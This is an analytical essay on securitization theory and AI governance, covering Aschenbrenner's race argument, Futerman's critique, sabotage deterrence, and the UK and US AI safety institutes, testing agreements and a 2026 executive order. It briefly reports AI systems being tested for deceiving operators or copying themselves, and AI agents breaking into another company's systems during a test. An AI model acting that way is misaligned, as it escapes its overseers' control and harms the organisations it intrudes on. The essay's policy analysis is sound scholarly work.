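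The ozone agreement fits Sears's theory in that Washington and Moscow both joined and neither treated the other as the threat. But the negotiators relied on timetables, trade rules and regular scientific reviews, and used nothing resembling emergency powers. By the Copenhagen definition, the agreement looks more like risk-based governance than macrosecuritization, even if some of the warnings were about survival. If so, one of Sears's best examples of success supports patient regulation at least as much as it supports calling something a threat to humanity.

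### How far ten cases can go

The two cases differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference mattered. CFCs had no military value, a few companies made most of them, and substitutes were within reach. They were not a source of national power, so nobody framed them as one. The atomic bomb had just ended a war. States may cooperate when they have little to lose, in which case nationalist framing would be a result of high stakes, not the reason talks fail.

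Some of the verdicts are also open to dispute. Belfield, who admired Sears's work, doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme ever. This is a serious objection, because Sears's own definition requires a response that reduces the danger. He also asked why Sears had left out the 1972 limits on anti-ballistic missiles, which Belfield considered an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Washington and Moscow agreed to those limits largely to keep nuclear deterrence stable. They restrained themselves for the sake of national security, which the theory gives little reason to expect.

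Other scholars explain the nuclear failure differently. Lewis-Jones argues that nuclear states keep their arsenals because being a nuclear power has become part of their identity, even though deterrence puts their survival at risk. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears but emphasizes timing more. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about how dangerous it was. By the time most of them agreed, institutions had grown up around it that made it hard to give up. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, compare the 1940s talks with the climate negotiations of 1987–1992 and find that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global dangers, or roughly, treat them as permanent.

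Sears found a recurring pattern in the hard cases, where giving something up would weaken a state against its rivals. AI looks like one of those cases, which is a good reason to worry about it. But ten cases with four partial successes, at least two of them doubtful, are too few to establish a general law. They also can't show that different words would have changed the result.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and Futerman's reply

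Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment firm, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and to speed up research so much that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would soon follow. He thought the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear weapons. He also thought the AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and he expected the US government to take control through an effort he called "the Project".

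Aschenbrenner also worried about safety. He wanted the United States to be one or two years ahead, because a lead of one or two months would leave no time to be careful. With a comfortable lead, the Project could spend an extra six months making sure its systems did what people wanted. He summed up his position in three principles: governments should treat superintelligence as a security issue, the United States has to stay ahead, and "We must not screw it up".

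Gideon Futerman, a researcher who works on existential risk, replied a month later using Sears's theory. He thought Aschenbrenner was presenting a choice as a forecast, and was making a national race more likely by telling officials that it was coming and that they had to win it. Futerman argued that expert communities had influenced earlier securitizations, so a persuasive essay from inside the AI world could matter. He also noted that Aschenbrenner likened his peers to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Szilard and Oppenheimer had tried and failed to limit the weapons they helped create, and Teller had pushed for ever larger bombs.

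Futerman counted words in Aschenbrenner's essay to show that his real referent object was the nation. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" 6 times. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China.

These counts are weak evidence. The essay is about 165 pages long, so "national security" appears roughly once every five pages, and Futerman doesn't compare it with a similar text to show whether that is a lot. The phrase is also the ordinary name for an area of government, whereas a writer can refer to humanity as "the world", "people" or "us". Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to controlling systems smarter than their makers, and he could have written it without using the word "humanity".

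Futerman's quotations make his case better. Aschenbrenner writes that "the United States must win". He worries most about China or another adversary stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before progress takes off. He dismisses proposals to pause, writing that "they are clearly not the way". By ranking the dangers this way and rejecting a pause, Aschenbrenner puts the nation first, however often he mentions humanity. His referent object is often the "free world", which is larger than a state, but Futerman is probably right that in practice this means the United States and its allies against China.

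### From framing to racing

Futerman's central claim is that national securitization leads to a race. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A speaker names the nation as the thing to protect and a rival state as the threat.
2. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, then coming second endangers the nation's survival, and being first becomes the way to protect it.
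3. Anything that costs time, such as a pause, outside checks or a joint international project, starts to look dangerous in itself.
4. The rival sees all this and draws the same conclusion, which seems to prove that the speaker was right.

Futerman adds that a government can keep racing when it has no real competitor. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" that favoured the Soviet Union when the United States was actually ahead. He also thinks the lead Aschenbrenner describes would be hard to use, because the country would need to feel threatened enough to get ahead and then calm enough to slow down while its rival was catching up.

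The weakest link is between the first two steps. Officials can call AI a national security matter and respond with export controls or tests of new models, without deciding that they must build superintelligence first. To decide that, they also need to believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. A government that already believed this might race regardless of what advocates said. Futerman accepts that material facts affect how easily people can securitize an issue, but he thinks framing is the deciding factor. His argument is more convincing at the third step, because a framing can affect which options officials take seriously even when it doesn't create the rivalry. The rivalry predates the essay, since US government bodies were already writing about AI as a contest with China in 2019.

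Readers who replied to Futerman online disagreed about how much he had shown. One had come away from Aschenbrenner's essay convinced that national security was the most promising route, and now felt "a little chastened". But this reader also noted that Futerman had left out Aschenbrenner's belief that researchers could solve the safety problem in a matter of months. A short lead would then be very valuable, but even two years would help very little if the problem takes decades or has no solution. The two men probably disagree most about how hard the safety problem is, and securitization theory cannot settle that.

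Another reader agreed that Aschenbrenner was wrong to call his conclusion inevitable, but thought he was still more likely to be right about the best course. A third objected to Futerman's claim that national framings are dangerous by definition, which he had based on Sears's definition of failure because it includes an inadequate response. The reader replied, "You can't prove facts about the world by definition." Futerman conceded that he had worded the claim badly and that the definition was slippery, since states might act effectively even where macrosecuritization fails.

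The same reader asked what option was left except talking to national security officials, who might have influence with Republicans, if neither a pause nor a humanity-wide framing was likely to succeed. Futerman answered that ordinary measures such as technical standards and model evaluations were already making progress without any emergency, and that national securitization could undermine them. He considered Aschenbrenner's approach worse than these measures. His answer is fair if ordinary politics moves fast enough, which the reader doubted.

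Futerman also drew a lesson from the physicists of the 1940s, who he said turned to activism after the Manhattan Project, when they had lost much of their access. Many did, but Bohr, Franck and Szilard had all tried earlier, with good access, and failed. That history is probably more worrying than Futerman's version for AI researchers who hope to influence a national project from within.

### When national measures protect everyone

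Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's theory but think what a government sees as the threat matters more than whom it wants to protect. If several states fear the same thing, each can protect the others by protecting itself. Suppose a government worries that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. It could require AI companies to limit what their models can do in biology, and require sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. The government would be acting for its own citizens, but preventing the creation of a pathogen would also protect people in other countries to which it could have spread.

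Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states also share a motive, because all of them want to keep their monopoly on the use of force and none would gain from a technology that gives small groups the power of an army or that nobody can control. Each state might first act alone, then negotiate over whatever it could not handle by itself. They cite biological weapons as a precedent, which they say states gave up for national security reasons before negotiating the convention. By their account, the United States ended its own programme to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the risk of biological attack fell for everyone. The Soviet programme that Belfield mentions makes this precedent weaker than they suggest. The Soviet Union did not follow the American example, and the convention had no inspections that could have revealed this.

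If governments see a rival state as the threat, their measures tend to work against each other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells expect such governments to militarize AI, spend more to get ahead and act less cautiously, with less chance of an agreement. In the extreme case, a state that saw a rival close to an overwhelming advantage might attack the rival's data centres. Some measures still help everyone, such as better protection of model weights.

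Lewis-Jones goes further, arguing that protecting humanity will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. It is part of their security, since a nuclear war that ended civilization would end the state too. On this view, advocates should combine the two framings by persuading each government that its own survival depends on everyone's. This seems right for a pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, because either would also harm the country it came from. It is harder to apply to superintelligence as Aschenbrenner describes it, where one country's gain is another's loss. A government can also hold both beliefs at once, as Truman's did in 1946.

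### Sabotage or agreement

Two later works start from the idea that superintelligence could decide the balance of power. Both reject a US crash programme to build it, but they recommend quite different alternatives.

Dan Hendrycks, whose centre had published the extinction statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a rival approached sole control of superintelligence, any great power would sabotage the rival's project, first by hacking and other covert means and, if those failed, by bombing the computers. Everyone can foresee this and so has a reason not to rush, which they compare to nuclear deterrence. The rest of their strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights, and to strengthen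 the country's economy and military, for example by making more chips at home.

Hendrycks moved from a sentence about humanity to a strategy for states, but he still wanted to prevent a reckless race. So national language doesn't always lead to racing. In this strategy, the rival's fear is supposed to hold each side back. Keeping AI from terrorists also addresses a shared threat, because China has as much reason as the United States to want the plan to work.

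Corin Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself, because a race could endanger the national security it is meant to protect. The case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational enough to know it. But then a state's rivals would know it too, and might go to war before the race was over. They add that a race would leave less time to learn how to control the system, and that a government that won would hold so much power that its own democracy might not survive.

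Katzke and Futerman draw on game theory to explain why an agreement might hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other's promise to stop. They think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both hold back and would race only out of fear that the other is racing. If so, reliable verification would remove much of the reason to race. Futerman had also argued in his earlier critique that AI should be easier to negotiate over than the atomic bomb, because one side already had the bomb in 1946, whereas nobody yet has superintelligence. But companies and armies already profit from the systems that lead towards it, so holding back would mean giving up gains now.

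In Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy, the danger of an attack on a leading AI project deters a race. Katzke and Futerman count the same danger among the main reasons not to race. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each side can do limited damage without starting a war, which is a demanding assumption. An agreement requires each side to be able to detect cheating, and the Soviet biological programme shows how badly detection can fail. Both approaches need governments to know a good deal about each other's AI projects, so the secrecy of a national project would work against either of them.

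### Who speaks for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question the assumption made so far that protecting humanity would be the safer aim if states could agree on it. They respond to an earlier article in which Sears proposed "existential security", a security policy centred on the survival of humankind. They warn that this policy could become the practice of "a global security elite", working within the existing hierarchy of states and extending it.

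Their first reason is that humanity is not a ready-made group with one set of interests. Some people cause far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it. Powerful states have also used "humanity" and "civilization" to justify violence against people they excluded from those categories. Whoever defines humanity and decides how to protect it gains great power, and may present their own interests as everyone's.

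Hobson and Corry also worry about treating risks as threats. An emergency response can end when the threat does, but there is always another risk, so an emergency response to planetary risks might never end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2019 considered worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilization. They also doubt that changing the referent object of security would end national ways of thinking about it, because people developed the concept to defend sovereign states.

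The Baruch Plan supports their objection. An American official presented it as a matter of humanity's survival, but the Soviet government thought it would let the United States keep the bomb while an authority that Moscow could not veto inspected Soviet territory. The Soviet view was self-serving but not absurd. Sears's theory has a similar difficulty, since it relies on agreement among the three states most able to destroy humanity to protect it.

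Sears had seen part of the problem himself. In a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences between people. He thought a global priority needed a truly global discussion, because different communities might fear different things and want different responses. But he conceded the objection more than he answered it, because he did not say how such a discussion would bind the great powers.

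Protecting humanity doesn't require giving someone the power to rule it. Lewis-Jones describes a debate between two scholars of nuclear politics. Campbell Craig wants a world state that controls all the weapons of war, which is what Hobson and Corry fear. Daniel Deudney wants states to limit one another's weapons through agreements they can verify, and he thinks they are far more likely to accept this than to arm a central authority. The Montreal Protocol worked somewhat like this. No world government enforced it, and poorer countries got more time and money because they had done less to cause the damage. An AI agreement on this model would spread power more widely than Baruch's authority would have, though the few states that can build the most advanced systems would probably still write most of its terms.

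## Which claims governments accepted

Advocates need an audience to accept their warning, whether the threat is to humanity or to the nation, and the concept of audience is the weakest part of securitization theory. In *'Securitization' revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote another scholar's complaint that the Copenhagen School left the concept "radically underdeveloped". Wæver himself agreed that it needed a better definition.

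Without a clear test for whether an audience has accepted a claim, two researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same case. One suggested test is a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot, and a government may change one for reasons unrelated to the claim. Both problems apply when advocates cite a new government institute as proof that their warning worked.

### Formal and moral support

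*Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures* (Roe 2008) draws on work by Thierry Balzacq to separate two kinds of support. The public gives moral support when it agrees that something is a security issue. A body such as a parliament gives formal support when it authorizes extraordinary measures to deal with that issue. Roe studied Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Tony Blair did not have the public's moral support, but Parliament voted for the war and it went ahead. Roe concluded that formal support matters more, and that securitization has two stages, identifying a threat and then mobilizing against it.

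Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the people whose agreement empowers someone to act. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) add that an audience can matter either because a state's rules require the audience's consent or because the people involved believe they need it. A prime minister might, for example, refuse to act without an ally's approval even though no law requires it.

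The enabling audience can also be in another country. US officials have described Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max points out in *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) that European firms, publics and policymakers will decide whether that claim succeeds.

For AI safety advocates in the United States, formal support has to come from the president, who directs the agencies, and from Congress, which gives them money and new powers. The government tests AI companies' models under voluntary agreements, so a company could prevent a test by refusing to hand over its model. Companies whose leaders signed the extinction statement are therefore also part of the audience that decides what happens.

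### The safety institutes of 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. His technology secretary reported the announcement in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). The institute grew out of an existing government taskforce, and ministers launched it at the Bletchley summit.

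*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Officials had accepted much of what the advocates were saying. They named humanity as something to protect and made loss of control one of four testing priorities, which meant checking whether systems could deceive their operators or copy themselves. The other priorities were misuse, weak safeguards, and societal harms such as bias and manipulation.

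Governments did not accept that there was an emergency. The institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and had no say over whether a company released one. Officials also gave national security as a reason for having a state institute, because some tests require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

The US Commerce Department created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency. In its 2024 strategy, NIST gave the institute two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. In August 2024, the institute made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

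By the Copenhagen School's definition, both governments had politicized AI risk without securitizing it. They spent public money and asked companies to cooperate, but they did not suspend any rules.

### From safety to security

Both institutes changed their names in 2025, and their stated aims changed too:

| Body | Stated aim | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Avoid surprise to the UK and humanity | Misuse, harms to society, weak safeguards, loss of control |
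| UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Protect citizens and national security | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse |
| US AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Advance the science of AI safety | Tests, definitions, voluntary safety standards |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Help American AI companies innovate and keep their systems secure | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, flaws in foreign AI systems |

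Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, announced the British change on 14 February 2025 at a security conference in Munich. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised to protect British citizens and those of allies from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but it gained a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

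Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. He said other projects in his department would deal with bias. He also cited Yoshua Bengio's international report as saying that risks could come "from the models themselves". The press release had not mentioned loss of control, but Kyle was still telling Parliament to take it seriously.

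Critics thought the change was real. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute says the government appeared to be turning away from safety towards national security. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the new partnership with a defence laboratory, which it took as a sign of growing interest in using AI for defence. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said it had focused on security from the start.

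The 2023 plans only partly support Hogarth's account. They covered security, but also bias and effects on democracy. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which would also fit its former name, the AI Safety Institute.

The American change was sharper. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it on 3 June 2025 in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he also gave CAISI a list of national security tasks. He accepted security as a reason to test AI companies' products, but not to regulate the companies.

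He also told CAISI to look for hidden flaws in adversaries' AI systems, to assess how the United States compared with its competitors, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation. Its security testing was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control was not on the list. The word "demonstrable" doesn't really explain the omission, since testers can measure whether a system can copy itself much as they measure whether it can help someone make a weapon.

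Carvao's *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (2025) interpreted the new name as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, emphasized that the core mission had survived with bipartisan support. Carvao seems right about the stated purpose and MacKenzie about the practical work. The change meant little for advocates worried about biological weapons, but those worried about systems escaping human control lost the institute's public commitment to the problem.

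### The testing agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments, whereas a year earlier Lutnick had instructed CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations.

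CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The US government could now examine models from five leading developers before public release. Scientists at the international dialogues had been asking for outside testing since 2023, but wanted it to be mandatory, with a way to stop unsafe systems. Testing remained voluntary under the agreements, and Executive Order 14409 kept access voluntary a month later.

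Concern about loss of control may have returned to a limited extent. Microsoft said it would work with government scientists to test systems "in ways that probe unexpected behaviours", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Unexpected behaviours could include a system deceiving its operators, but also ordinary faults.

Budgets suggest how seriously each government took the danger. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that CAISI would receive about $10 million in 2026, while the British institute had £360 million in government funding. The two figures may cover different periods, and CAISI can borrow experts from better-funded agencies, but $10 million is still very little for a government that believes its survival is at stake.

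### Calls to pause

Advocates have had much less success asking for AI development to slow down. In March 2023, Elon Musk and others signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The signatories wanted laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. This was a complete securitizing move, with a threat, a deadline and an extraordinary measure. The laboratories kept training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

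The letter did not win formal support for its main demand. It may still have made testing look moderate by comparison, and Britain had a safety institute within eight months. This effect is plausible but very hard to prove, because the extinction statement and better models were also released during those months.

A second attempt came from inside the industry in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. President Trump disagreed. Axios reported that he replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, and the Associated Press reported that he promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary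 accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

Trump had accepted some checks on how companies build AI but refused any limit on how fast they build it. He did not change his position even though two of the leading developers sided with the advocates. Either company could have slowed down alone, but neither could make its competitors slow down without the government.

### Advocacy and its rivals

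It is tempting to conclude that advocates called AI a threat and governments then turned it into a security matter. The dates allow several other explanations:

| Date | Advocacy | Government action | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter, extinction statement | | ChatGPT, released in late 2022, spreads quickly |
| October–November 2023 | First dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists | UK and US safety institutes | |
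| February–July 2025 | Scientists' Shanghai statement | Both institutes renamed; US pledge to vet models | New governments in both countries |
| April–May 2026 | Scientists' London statement on cyberattacks | New CAISI agreements | Claude Mythos Preview |
| July–October 2026 | Calls to slow development | White House accord, more money for the UK institute | Security incidents involving AI agents |

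The case that advocacy influenced governments is strongest for 2023. British ministers adopted the language of humanity and loss of control, and they chose Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, to lead the international report that Kyle later cited. But Donelan gave a different reason for the institute in her foreword, where she called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". Many of the advocates were reacting to the same advances. If ChatGPT alarmed both scientists and ministers, the warnings would have come before the institutes even if they had little effect on the decision to create them.

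Claude Mythos Preview may have hurried officials into the 2026 agreements, but it can't have given them the idea. Anthropic announced the model in April and held it back from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The agreements followed a few weeks later. Reuters reported that they came as US officials were growing alarmed about the model's hacking abilities, and that they fulfilled a pledge the Trump administration had made in July 2025. The two earlier agreements were made before that pledge.

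The public learned in July 2026 that AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems during a test, too late to explain the agreements in May. Incidents like this better explain Britain's decision in October to give its institute another £120 million, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the funding alongside them. Two days before that announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Governments seldom put together a budget in two days, so the PHP scare probably affected how people reacted to the funding more than the decision to provide it.

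Competition with China explains things that advocacy does not, such as CAISI's work on adversaries' systems. It explains the British institute less well, since Britain has no leading AI developer to protect. Nor does it easily explain a request reported in September 2026, in which the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from testers in Britain, a US ally, until the US had reviewed them. The US government seems more likely to have wanted first access to a valuable technology, although officials may have feared leaks to China. In October, the British institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

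Agencies also have their own interests. An institute with "safety" in its name had reason to worry about its future under Trump, and describing its existing tests as national security work was a sensible way to survive. Bourbeau suggests that officials may change their practice first and find the language for it later. This fits the British case, where officials were planning tests based on secret knowledge 15 months before Kyle put "security" in the name. But self-interest can explain almost any outcome. If the institute had kept its old name, one could say its staff were protecting their reputation among scientists.

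Both name changes followed a change of government, but Britain had moved to the left and the United States to the right, so party politics matters less than the timing suggests. Australia evidently takes the security risks seriously without having renamed its AI Safety Institute, which agreed in May 2026 to work with its British counterpart on AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

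Drafts and minutes from before April 2026 could help separate these explanations by showing whether CAISI was already negotiating with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI when Mythos appeared. Comparing countries would also help, because the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos. If measured capabilities drive policy, Britain should have responded sooner or more strongly than similar countries that had only heard the warnings. If agencies' interests drive it, their responsibilities should keep growing even when tests find little new.

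The best test of advocacy's influence would be whether governments accepted demands that nobody else was making. Security agencies would want to test models for hacking skills even without prompting from AI safety groups. They would be much less likely to demand that companies spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and neither the British nor the US government has required this. Loss of control, the other distinctive concern, appeared in Britain's plans in 2023 but not in Lutnick's list in 2025. Advocacy probably helped shape the first British institute, but there is much less reason to think it turned either institute towards national security.

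### Similar words in three jurisdictions

The US and British bodies diverged after a similar start. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, find this pattern on a larger scale in the United States, the European Union and China. All three governments talk about AI safety and risk, but Guo and Zhang argue that each has redefined the danger as something its institutions are already equipped to handle.

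They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Software moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. Guo and Zhang then drew a network for each jurisdiction, linking terms that kept company more often than chance would predict. To measure the link between two terms, *x* and *y*, they used normalized pointwise mutual information:

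NPMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −log *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows containing *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share containing both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only appear together.

They also measured how many links each term had (degree centrality), which they took as a sign of what a government sees as the problem. They took how well connected a term's neighbours were (eigenvector centrality) as a sign of how the government acts on that problem.

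| | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | "High risk" (0.367) | "Risk" (0.388) | *Anquan* (0.286) |
| Term with the best-connected neighbours | "Conformity assessment" (0.455) | "Education" (0.437) | "Generated content" (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" or *anquan* | "Health" (0.517) | "Robustness" (0.383) | "Stability" (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that needs certification before sale, much like a medical device. The United States treats it as a technical system whose risks each sector manages for itself, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the distinction that caused an argument in London is hard to express in Chinese.

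If Guo and Zhang are right, persuading a government that AI is dangerous does very little to determine what it will do. The same warning could lead to product certificates in the EU and to controls on what chatbots may say in China. They think this also makes international coordination very difficult, because governments that use the same words are regulating different things.

The evidence is much stronger for Europe than for the US. In the US texts, "robustness" appears in exactly 15 windows, as does "reliability", the next closest term to "safety". A word that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, so each word probably occurs only once, which is far too little to show what American officials mean by safety. In the European texts, "health" appears in 975 windows and shares 715 of them with "safety".

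Education, employment and privacy are also prominent in the American network. That emphasis seems closer to the Biden administration's policy than to Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, and a single network for 2023 to 2025 obscures the change from one to the other. Guo and Zhang also assume that all three governments have securitized AI. The EU may have taken the warnings seriously without securitizing AI by the Copenhagen School's test, because certifying a product before sale is ordinary regulation.

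## Who gains authority

Wæver distrusted securitization partly because it lets the state and its elites change the rules. In 2026 the Trump administration treated AI as a security matter. It set up a voluntary review of new models, forced a company to cut off access to two of them, excluded the same company from military work, and put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force. AI safety advocates had asked for something like the first two measures, but in a different form.

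### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he called off a signing on 21 May. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, by the law firm McDermott, describes how his earlier AI orders had mostly removed rules. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still rejects "overly burdensome regulation" in its opening section, but adds that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations".

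In Section 3, which deals with frontier models, Trump gave officials 60 days to design a process that would work roughly like this:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
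3. The Director of the NSA decides. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Everything the developer does here is voluntary. The 30 days are a maximum and end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before its public release. Section 3 also bars officials from treating it as authority for any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. That sentence seems to be the result of an argument about licensing, but the signed text doesn't show whether anyone added it after 21 May.

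The order is narrower than most advocates would want, because only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that deceived its testers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review could also miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days were too short to find the problem. It also says that Trump left officials to define "covered frontier model" and relied on existing agency funds.

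### The NSA and the civilian agencies

The NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the order it shares the work with several civilian bodies:

| Task | Who leads or decides | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests and threshold | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, president's science adviser, NIST |
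| Deciding that a model is covered | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Director of CISA |
| Framework for voluntary access | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Defence of civilian federal systems | CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director |

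Civilian officials outnumber the NSA on most of these tasks, so the order is hardly a military takeover of AI policy. But the NSA's director alone makes the decision that triggers early access. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls Trump's choice of the NSA significant, since he could have given the decision to a civilian body such as NIST. NIST's director must be consulted about the tests but not about whether a particular model is covered. The order does not mention CAISI, the part of NIST that already had testing agreements with five developers.

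There is a good case for using the NSA, which probably knows more about hacking than any civilian agency. British officials had argued in 2023 that some tests need knowledge only governments have. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it has a use for models that are good at finding security flaws. On 5 June Trump issued a related memorandum that, according to the Congressional Research Service, tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff. So the officials who judge a model's dangers work alongside people who want to use it. This could make them better testers, but it also gives them a reason to value access to a model more than restraint in building it.

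Ropes & Gray expects that companies could come to feel obliged to accept voluntary terms. If most developers submit their models, a developer that refuses may look reckless to customers and courts. A developer might also struggle to know in advance whether its model is covered, because the criteria are classified. Bigo and the Paris School would recognize this kind of growth in authority.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

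On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary framework, the government used a compulsory power to bar foreign nationals from the Anthropic models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Access returned around 1 July, after 18 or 19 days, depending on the account.

The government used export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so a restriction based on nationality can affect a foreign engineer in California as well as a customer in Berlin. Companies that sell online access to a model rarely know every user's citizenship, which probably explains why Anthropic turned the models off for Americans too.

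The Congressional Research Service describes the episode as the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That describes the effect fairly, though the restriction itself applied only to foreign nationals. The researchers present it to Congress as an alternative to the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409. The two did not conflict legally, because Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing only under Section 3, and another section preserved all of agencies' existing powers. The new tests were also not due until 1 August, so officials had no finished process to use in June.

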